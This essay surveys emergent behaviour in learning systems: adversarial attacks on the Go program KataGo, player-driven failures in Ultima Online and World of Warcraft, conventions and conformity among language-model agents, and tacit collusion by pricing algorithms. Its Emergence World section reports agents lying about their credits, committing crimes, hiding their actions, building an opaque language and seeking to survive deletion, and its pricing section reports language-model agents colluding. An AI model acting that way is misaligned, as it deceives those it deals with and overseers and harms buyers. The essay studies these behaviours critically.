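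The gift attack exploits a different weakness. Most versions of Go forbid a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. The attacker sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of this rule. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The rule rarely changes which move is best, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

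The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. The new attacker at 512 visits took less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat, but it had little success against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding it. They think it may therefore be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. In their arms race, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

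### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the weakness, but nobody seems to have shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers on 24 games containing rings. According to the project's own summary, the mixed network defends better against the original attacker than a purely convolutional one does, but Tseng and colleagues describe the mixed network as still vulnerable. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview adapted by Go Magic, Wu discusses circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

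KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results for rings, and general strength is poor evidence of how the new networks handle them. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the networks to find out.

That July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone head start in each game (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He had studied the program for months, and in the deciding game he played good, ordinary Go, concentrating on territory and avoiding fighting, so the match is not evidence of an unseen weakness. Before the match he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin needed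 two stones from KataGo, whereas Pelrine, using the ring, had given an earlier version a nine-stone head start.

### The advantage of a fixed target

One reply is that these attackers had an unfair advantage because they could play unlimited games against an opponent that never adapted, and could consult its network while choosing their moves. A human champion would also look weak if someone could practise for years against a copy of her that never learned.

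This is a fair point about how the attacks were found. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also show how much the automated attacker depended on information about its victim. But developers commonly release fixed versions of their programs, and anyone can download KataGo and practise against it. Once Pelrine understood the idea, he also needed neither the network nor many games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could keep learning during use, which would remove the fixed target, but they did not test this.

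Another reply is that self-play is too narrow and training should be improved. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* in 2019, trained in a league. Its main agents played against a large pool that included frozen copies of past agents. The league also contained exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Some exploiters trained only against the main agents and did not have to be good at anything else. In effect, the main agents trained against attackers like the one that beat KataGo.

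A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of strategies. It finds an equilibrium among them, trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds the response to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then to play each one third of the time. No strategy can beat that mix on average, so the method stops instead of cycling.

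In larger games, finding each best response takes a long training run. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that developers with a finite budget have to cut these runs short, which leaves the population full of half-trained players. Self-play remains the dominant method partly because it is easier to scale. Developers can also add variety by hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players modelled on common human types. Weak opponents like these might matter more than they seem to, since KataGo lost to one, but designers can include only the flaws they think of.

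### How far leagues help

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly measures how exploitable such agents are. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each of several two-player training methods, including a league and PSRO, and trained a new opponent to exploit it. Nearly all these agents were harder to exploit than one that had trained without a learning opponent. Yet the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against all of them, so none was close to an equilibrium. The comparison supports training against other learners, but an agent trained alone is an easy standard to beat, and the comparison does not measure how much a league adds to ordinary self-play.

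Self-play can also reduce exploitability by itself. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent called Solly that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker this way. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of training and trained an attacker against each frozen version. The attackers won about 1.0 per round from an early version and less and less from later ones. Liar's Poker is much smaller than Go, so a self-play agent presumably encounters a larger share of the game's possible situations.

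Wang and colleagues suggested that a league like AlphaStar's might be more robust than self-play for Go, though it would take more resources to train, and they did not train one. The nine-round arms race comes closest, as a very small league with one main agent and one exploiter. It protected KataGo from the attackers in the series, but all of them used rings, and an attacker trained separately still beat it. A bigger league might find more kinds of attack, though its exploiters would face the same pressure to settle on the first trick that works.

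An attacker's winnings also give only a lower bound on exploitability. Solly's attackers used a small network, and a larger one might have won more. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won only 4% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and did not improve with further training, yet the ninth attacker in the series won 42% against the same program at 65,536 visits. A developer who had tested the program only against the new attacker could have wrongly concluded that a moderate amount of search made it safe.

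## What large populations of players do to a designed world

A single weak opponent exposed the flaw in KataGo, but other surprises appear only when hundreds or thousands of people share a world, often without any of them trying to break anything. An early case is *Ultima Online*, a medieval fantasy game that Origin Systems launched in September 1997. Its designers had built a working ecology into the world, and players depleted it, largely by making shirts.

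Raph Koster, the lead designer of Ultima Online, explains in *UO's resource system* (2006) that every object was labeled with what it was made of, and every creature had a list of what it ate. A rabbit was made of a little fur and meat, and it ate grass. Wolves ate meat, and a pack combined its appetites and would attack a deer. If players killed the rabbits, the wolves would turn to the deer, and a dragon that could no longer find deer might look for food in a village. Creatures also grew stronger by surviving fights. In early tests, rabbits that players let escape became strong enough to kill whole packs of wolves.

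Ultima Online created animals from a fixed stock of materials, which Koster calls the resource bank in *UO's resource system, part 2*. Creating a sheep withdrew wool and meat, and these returned to the bank only when the items made from them no longer existed. Tailors improved by making clothes even if nobody wanted to buy them, so they killed sheep, turned the wool into shirts, and kept the shirts or sold them slowly. Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, mentions a character with more than ten thousand identical shirts in his house. Eventually the bank ran out of wool, and the game could not create more sheep.

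One tailor with a houseful of shirts would have done little harm, but the game had to hold many such players. According to Koster's later post *Did players destroy the UO ecology?*, the team first planned for about 250 people at a time and had to make the servers far larger after 50,000 signed up as testers.

Starr Long, the associate producer, remembered the collapse differently. He said players killed everything so fast that the game could not replace the animals. Ultima Codex's *Pimps and Dragons* (2014) repeats his version. Koster designed the ecology and has a reason to defend it, but Simpson, who thanked both men for their help, had described the closed stock and the hoarding by 1999. A player commenting on Koster's first article recalled that people hunted animals nearly to extinction, which fits either version. Koster adds that the programmers switched off the animals' more elaborate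 behaviour for a separate reason. Each creature constantly searched its surroundings and planned routes, which took too much computing.

### Fifty animals a day

Biologists often use the logistic model for a herd under hunting pressure like the one Long described. Suppose a region can feed at most *K* animals, and a small herd grows at a rate of *r* per day. A herd of *N* animals then gains *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) a day. The gain is largest at *N* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4, because a smaller herd has fewer parents and a larger one has less spare food. With *r* = 0.2 and *K* = 1,000, the largest gain is 50 animals a day, so players who kill more than that every day will eventually kill the whole herd.

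If each hunter kills two animals a day, a full herd of 1,000 settles at about 947 with five testers and about 724 with 20 hunters. Thirty hunters behaving exactly as the testers did kill 60 a day, and the full herd disappears in about 51 days. Extrapolating in a straight line from the two smaller groups would give a herd of about 575.

In Koster's version, the growth rate hardly matters. If the bank holds 100,000 units of wool and a shirt uses one, ten players with 10,000 shirts each will empty it. Neither faster-breeding sheep nor a week without hunting would help, because the wool would still be in the players' houses. Someone would have to destroy shirts or add wool. Simpson notes that Origin later changed how the bank refilled. Both versions begin with players killing too many sheep, but they require different repairs, so the designers needed to know which version was right before choosing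 one.

### Corrupted Blood

In September 2005, Blizzard Entertainment added a dungeon called Zul'Gurub to *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game with millions of subscribers. Teams of up to 20 characters fought their way to its most powerful monster, Hakkar, who infected them with an effect called Corrupted Blood, which drained a character's health every few seconds and spread to anyone standing close by. Characters strong enough to reach Hakkar could survive it with some healing, and it soon wore off. Blizzard intended the effect to make that one fight harder and to stay in the dungeon.

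The designers had not considered pets. Hunters in the game fight alongside animals, which they can dismiss and call back later, and the program saved a dismissed animal in its current condition, including any infection. Some players dismissed infected animals during the fight and called them back in a crowded city, where the infection spread to nearby players. It also spread to shopkeepers and other characters controlled by the program, which did not die or show symptoms and so kept infecting their customers.

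New players' characters died within seconds, revived, and often caught the infection again. Some healers stayed to treat strangers. Others fled the cities, sometimes carrying the infection with them, and a few spread it on purpose. Blizzard tried to impose a quarantine, but players would not comply. The company finally restarted servers and changed the game so pets could no longer carry the infection out of the dungeon.

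Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people that one case infects. If *R* is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. If *R* is 0.5, one case leads on average to only one more in total before the outbreak dies out. *R* depends on how often a carrier infects others and how long the carrier stays infectious.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a carrier in a busy square infects someone every four seconds. A weak character who dies after two seconds infects half a person on average, so an outbreak among weak characters alone would fade. A strong character who lasts 12 seconds infects three, and a shopkeeper who carries the effect for an hour could infect 900. A disease normally slows down as it runs out of people to infect, but here dead characters came back to life and could catch it again. Twenty testers fighting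 Hakkar would have seen none of this, because the effect could not have spread beyond the 20 of them, however contagious it was.

In *The Untapped Potential of Virtual Game Worlds to Shed Light on Real World Epidemics* (2007), Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman argued that such outbreaks could be useful for research. Those who build mathematical models of epidemics have to assume how people will behave, but in a game they can watch real players decide whether to help, flee or come and look. The epidemiologist Ran Balicer, also writing in 2007, compared the case with the spread of SARS and avian influenza.

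The main doubt is whether people act the same way when dying loses them only a few minutes. A player who visits an infected city out of curiosity might not visit a hospital ward for the same reason. Blizzard had not planned an experiment, so most evidence of the players' behaviour comes from recollections and forum posts. Although the case is good evidence that behaviour can defeat a quarantine, it is a poor basis for estimating how many people would break one.

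### Agreeing on a letter

Researchers can rerun a population of language-model agents as often as their budget allows, whereas nobody could rerun the Corrupted Blood outbreak without the pets to see what difference they made. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 such agents play a naming game.

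The program repeatedly picked two agents at random and had each name a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. Otherwise both lost 50. The prompt included a record of the agent's last five games but not the fact that the agent belonged to a group. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Groups settled on a single letter by about the 15th round with every model except the oldest Llama. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

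Any letter would have worked equally well, but each model's groups favoured certain letters, in some cases even when the individual agents had no such preference. When Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a bias. By the third game they picked M 56% of the time.

The difference came from how agents reacted to failed matches. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded, so once M was slightly more common, it succeeded more often and its lead grew.

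A designer could look for such quirks by giving a single agent invented histories. With two letters and five remembered games there are 1,024 full histories to try, but with ten letters there are ten billion.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

The researchers then planted agents in a group that had already agreed on one letter, and these agents always used the other. In theoretical models, the share needed to overturn a convention is between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with human players found a threshold of about 25%. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%. It was lowest in groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one planted agent was enough, and highest for Llama 2, where the planted agents had to be a majority.

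The threshold also depended on which letter the group was using, because a letter that the model's groups tended to settle on anyway was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any planted agents. For most models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

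Critics objected that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model repeats what it has read about similar experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) agrees that more work is needed and mentions preliminary results on how groups differ from individuals. The objection has some force against the finding that groups reach agreement, since published naming games end that way. It is less convincing for the thresholds, because a model repeating the literature would presumably have produced thresholds nearer 25% than 2% or 67%.

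### A thousand agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, describes a related experiment in which agents earn nothing for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Öz covered it in the ScienceAlert article *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026). Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. One at a time, agents see a list of everyone else's opinions and choose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

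Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and his co-authors call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

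If everyone chose again according to this formula, a lead of *m* would become tanh(β*m*), which is roughly β*m* while the lead is small. With β = 1.5, a lead of 10% grows to 15% and then 22%. With β = 0.8, it shrinks to 8% and then 6%. So β has a threshold at 1, as *R* does in an epidemic. Above the threshold, a small lead grows until *m* = tanh(β*m*). For β = 1.5, it levels off at 86%, with about 93% of agents on one side.

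Full agreement then requires the last few agents to join the majority at the same moment by chance, which happens easily only in small groups. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that, for quick agreement, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.15 for ten agents and 1.96 for 50. Agents with a β of 1.5 would therefore agree quickly in a group of ten, but probably not in a group of 50.

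For most models, β also fell as groups grew. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. Few runs support the largest figures. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement comes from three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

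The cause of the limit is also disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because agents still recognise a three-to-one majority in a large group but lose track of a narrow one. De Marzo's team had found no major difference when it gave models simple counting tasks of different lengths, and concluded that the social framing of the prompt matters. The limit applies to agents that read a list of everybody's opinions. In the naming game, where each agent remembered only a few recent partners, groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as small ones.

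De Marzo told Öz that agents that behave well individually can settle into a bad collective state purely by conforming. His experiment shows how conformity could cause this, but it did not test whether agents would settle on a worse option, because neither option was better than the other.

### Five towns

Emergence AI, an enterprise AI start-up (Fortune, 2026), built a much richer world. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 locations, live weather and news, and over 120 tools, or actions an agent could take. Each agent started with a role, such as scientist or mediator, and three credits. Agents constantly lost energy, spent credits to recharge, and died if their energy ran out. They earned credits by presenting their achievements and winning one another's votes, and could pass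 laws with 70% support.

The five towns differed only in their language models. Four ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. The table combines data from the company's paper with the crime totals that SAN, a news outlet, gives for the Gemini and Grok towns.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
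| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 237 | 12 |

Crime levels did not determine which towns survived. Every agent in the Gemini town survived, despite 683 crimes there, while the GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another but died within a week because they did not earn enough to recharge. The Grok town lasted four days. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour, which Akkil and colleagues classify as rubber-stamping.

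### What counted as a crime

The company defined a crime as the successful use of a tool to punch an agent, steal its credits, or set fire to a building. It had built these tools and labelled them illegal, and says it included them to create moral dilemmas. The instructions also gave some encouragement by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though they added that violence was criminal. The mediator's instructions were to use "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's were to "take what you can". In the Grok town, the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the mediator, who punched back.

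Every town received the same instructions, so the gap between 0 and 683 still suggests a real difference between the models. But the totals are weak evidence of what the agents would do in a town without a punching tool. The crimes were also a different kind of surprise from Corrupted Blood, because Blizzard never intended a plague in the cities, whereas Emergence had written every crime into the program.

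The deceptions come closer to an unplanned strategy. Agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, while the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The company had not built a tool for this, and the Claude agents, which committed no crimes, did it most. A lie told to five agents counted as five, so the Claude town's 29 flagged deceptions came from only about six episodes, and 11 of the 29 belonged to experiments the agents had openly declared.

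### One run of each

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and got broadly similar outcomes, but they report only one "representative" run per town. They don't say how many runs there were, how they chose among them, or how much the totals varied. If a second Gemini run had produced 300 crimes, the reported 683 could not be treated as typical. They decline to rank the models on this evidence, and note that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

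This matters most for the paper's claim of normative drift, that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. SAN reports that Claude agents began breaking the rules when they saw others get ahead that way. The paper's evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. After another agent burned down its home twice, the Claude agent responded by threatening that agent once and stealing from it twice. The threat was not a crime by the paper's definition. The difference among Grok agents was much larger and in the other direction, with violations making up 4.6% of actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The surrounding agents may well affect behaviour, but each town was run only once, so the difference could also come from the roles the Grok agents happened to have or from who attacked whom first.

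The paper also suggests that early behaviour could predict how a town will end up, since the towns had diverged within a week. But two of the five were dead or nearly dead by then, so their fate would have been easy to predict. In the mixed town, an automated classifier had flagged 127 violations after seven days and 600 by the end, with the largest daily increase on the 11th day. Five towns are too few to test a forecasting method, and the researchers did not try one on new runs.

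Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, told Live Science that "the danger is overinterpreting single runs" (*AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*). Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University regarded the simulation as a way to explore what might happen rather than a forecast.

Emergence also has a commercial interest in the result. The paper concludes that developers need to run long tests with many agents as well as testing models individually, and Emergence's platform provides such long tests. The conclusion may still be right, and the company has released its prompts, settings and logs, so others can check the counts and repeat the experiment with different instructions.

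### Emergence World 2

The company released a second simulation in September 2026. According to the Bloomberg report *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different models, and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. The researchers said agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, tried to hide their actions, and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. When agents believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

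Barkley relates these findings to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier in the year, but gives no crime counts and no number of runs per model. The rules of the first simulation already included voting to remove an agent, so if the second kept that rule, the designers had supplied this behaviour too. The private language may be more interesting, since probably nobody programmed it. To find out whether the shocks caused it, the company would also need to run the same models several times each in worlds without shocks and see whether the language appeared there too.

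## How agents come to cooperate when nobody planned it

In the naming game, agents gained points only by choosing the same letter, so all of them benefited from agreeing. Learning agents sometimes also cooperate in games where each could gain more in the short term by exploiting the other, even though they have made no agreement and no designer has told them to cooperate. Cooperation can still benefit each agent if the game repeats, because an agent that exploits another may lose more from later retaliation than it gained.

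### One point now, two points later

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Defecting therefore saves a player one point whatever the other does. Two players who meet once and care only about their own scores will both defect, and each will lose one point more than if both had cooperated.

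In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If you have been cooperating with a tit-for-tat player and defect once, you lose no points in that round instead of 1. When you cooperate again in the next round, the other player copies your defection, so you lose 3 points instead of 1. If γ is the weight you give to the next round compared with this one, the defection gains you 1 point and loses you 2γ, which is worthwhile only if γ is below one half. Defecting for good has the same threshold, because you lose an extra point in every later round, or γ/(1 − γ) in total, which exceeds 1 when γ is above one half. Foerster and colleagues set γ at 0.96, so a single defection gained 1 point and lost 1.92.

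We can also read γ as the chance that there will be another round. If both players know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating fails, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Both players therefore defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Retaliation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since either would lose an extra point by cooperating alone. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, implies that the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. A designer who knows the rules, the points and γ may still not know how two learning agents will end up playing.

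### Learning about a learner

In these experiments, a strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A naive learner adjusts its five probabilities to raise its own reward and treats the other player's strategy as fixed. In 50 training runs from random starting points, pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and lost an average of 1.98 points a round. Random strategies don't retaliate consistently, so defecting early in training saves a point. Once both agents defect, neither risks losing the other's cooperation by continuing to defect.

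Foerster's team developed LOLA, a method that changes the quantity each agent tries to increase. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' strategies and *V*¹ the first agent's expected total reward. A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to increase *V*¹(θ¹, θ²). LOLA adjusts it to increase *V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own reward. That step depends on θ¹, so a LOLA agent can choose its strategy partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. If it answers defection with defection, the other agent's next step is towards cooperation.

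Pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat about 81% of the time and lost an average of 1.06 points a round. Nobody wrote tit-for-tat into LOLA, as programmers had written reciprocity into earlier programs. The result was still not very surprising, because the researchers were looking for reciprocity, tit-for-tat was already famous, and the agents had only five numbers to adjust.

The method also worked, less reliably, in a more complex game. A red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours on a small grid. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Naive learners took whatever was nearest, which gives each an expected total of zero. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour.

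The same learning rule, LOLA, led to heavy losses in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 point from them, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that LOLA agents tended to go straight early on, which teaches most learning opponents to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they lost an average of almost 86 points, while two naive learners lost almost nothing. A designer who had seen LOLA cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could easily have expected the LOLA pair to do better.

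### Extortion

Foerster's team checked whether an agent could profit by looking one step further ahead to anticipate LOLA's own update. In the prisoner's dilemma it could not, and both agents did slightly worse. The researchers took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA was stable, but they warned that a wider search might find a way to exploit it.

Lu, Foerster and colleagues carried out such a search. Their method, M-FOS, treats each complete match as a single move in a longer game. The opponent learns after every match, and M-FOS chooses its strategy for the next one to maximize its total reward over 100 matches. The method works without information about how the opponent learns.

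M-FOS discovered extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described mathematically in 2012. Suppose a player always defects after the other has defected, but cooperates only 80% of the time after the other has cooperated. If the opponent always cooperates, it loses an average of 1.4 points a round and the extortioner loses 0.8. If the opponent always defects, both lose 2. However the opponent plays, the extortioner's long-run average loss falls below 2 by twice as much as the opponent's. The opponent still does best by cooperating every time, even though the extortioner benefits more.

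M-FOS came close to this pattern against an opponent that always calculated its best reply, losing an average of only 0.71 points a round. It did even better against a naive learner, as the table from Lu and colleagues' tournament shows.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
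| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection. The learner changed its strategy too gradually to keep up, and would have lost less by defecting every time.

Whether M-FOS beat LOLA depended on how the researchers trained it. The version trained with a genetic algorithm won, while the version trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method roughly tied, at −1.03 to −1.02. Someone who had tried only the second method would have concluded that LOLA was as stable as it had looked in 2017.

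M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, mostly through tit-for-tat, although the same method produced extortion against naive learners in the same game. Lu and colleagues first trained the agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because the outcome would otherwise have depended heavily on the random starting strategies.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

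Cooperation that benefits the players can harm others. When two competing shops both keep their prices high, each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other, and buyers pay more. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements to do this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

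In their main simulation, two firms sell similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1 to make. Both set their prices at the same moment in every period, then see what the other charged. Buyers may also buy nothing. If *x*ᵢ = e^(4(2 − *p*ᵢ)), where *p*ᵢ is firm *i*'s price, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1),

and its profit is (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. A firm that cuts its price therefore takes many of its rival's customers but not all of them. If the firms met only once, they would be in equilibrium at a price of about 1.47. A single owner of both would charge about 1.92. The researchers let each program choose among 15 prices, from just below the first figure to just above the second.

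The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The situation *s* is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each, the table has 3,375 entries. The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging *p* in situation *s*. After each period, the program revises the entry it has just used:

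new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + γ × highest *Q* in the next situation].

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. In period *t*, the program picks a price at random with probability e^(−β*t*) and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. In the researchers' representative experiment, α was 0.15 and β was 0.000004, so a program was still choosing at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

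The programs could not send each other messages. They started with no information about the market, and each program's only objective was its own profit. But they had a memory of one period, which was enough to detect that the rival had cut its price.

### How close to a monopoly

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues divided the extra profit the programs earned by the extra profit a monopoly would earn:

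Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 under a monopoly, and each program earns 18, Δ is 0.8. The researchers tried 100 values of α with 100 values of β and ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across the whole range and was 0.85 in the representative experiment.

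High profits alone don't show that the prospect of retaliation kept the programs from undercutting each other, so the researchers removed the conditions that make retaliation work. Programs without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their profit gain, Δ, was small. Δ also fell when the programs gave less weight to future profits, reaching 0.16 at γ = 0.35. Even that may be mostly an artefact, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would give a Δ of about 0.12.

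The researchers also forced one program to undercut the other for a single period after both had settled on high prices, then let both continue as they had learned to. By the formula above, a firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.78 can earn about 10% more in that period. In the next period, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The two programs then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases returned to their earlier high prices within five to seven periods. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

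The program that had been made to cheat usually charged a low price in the second period as well, even though its rival had not yet retaliated when it set that price. If the forced cut was small, both programs charged less than the forced price before raising their prices again. A system that was only drifting back to its usual prices would not do that, so the pattern looks like learned punishment. The punishment was mild, since prices stayed above the competitive level throughout. The researchers never saw the programs punish a price cut by keeping prices low permanently, as many economic models assume. That strategy would trap the programs in a price war after the first random cut while both were still experimenting.

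Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and to 0.56 with four. It was below 0.6 when a second firm entered and left the market at random. None of these changes brought prices down to the competitive level.

### The argument about exploration

Two programs can also end up charging high prices because neither has learned properly. Suppose a program tries a low price a few times while its rival's price also happens to be low. The program earns little, records the low price as a bad choice and seldom tries it again. If the same thing happens to the rival, both keep charging high prices, even though either could gain by undercutting the other and would face no retaliation.

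In a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs that chose how much to produce held back output, which raises prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future could not have been responding to a threat, yet they held back even more. Critics of the 2020 result suspect that its high prices also come from poor exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes argued in 2021 that high prices depend on how the designer sets a program to learn.

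In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs in the earlier work explore mechanically, whereas theirs explore at random, and that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. A later paper from the same group, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), accepts that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible. It calls this spurious collusion and studies how it depends on the rate and manner of exploration.

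The forced price cuts support the reply, at least for the representative experiment, because programs that had merely failed to discover low prices would not punish a price cut. In about half the sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less than a best response would have earned. Profits also tended to be highest when the programs explored a great deal and learned slowly, the opposite of what we would expect if poor exploration explained the profits.

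In one of the 2020 paper's own checks, the researchers filled the table with very high starting values and switched off random choices. Each price a program tried returned less than its starting value, so the program worked through the others in turn. The programs then earned almost the full monopoly profit, which the paper describes as almost perfect collusion. But this exploration is mechanical, and distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence other than profit, which a forced price cut could provide.

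Buyers pay the same high price whether two programs have overlooked low prices or punish each other's price cuts. More exploration should lower the price in the first case, but in the second it could help the programs collude.

### From a simulation to a market

*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) replicates the 2020 study using a Python translation of the original Fortran program, and again finds values of Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the result, but the replication uses the same simulated market, so it can't show how real markets behave.

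The biggest obstacle to applying the result is how long the programs took to settle, which averaged 850,000 periods at the middle of the range of α and β. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would be about eight years. Profits started to rise well before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. With random exploration switched off, the new pairs recovered most of their extra profit in less than a tenth of the original time. A competition authority that tested one firm's program by itself, or against a different rival, could therefore miss the collusion at first.

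Language models need far less time, because they start with some knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents based on such models into a market of the same type. The agents were given the history of prices and profits and instructed to seek long-run profit. Nobody told them to collude, but within 300 periods they reached prices well above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers also found evidence that the agents avoided price cuts partly because of the risk of a price war.

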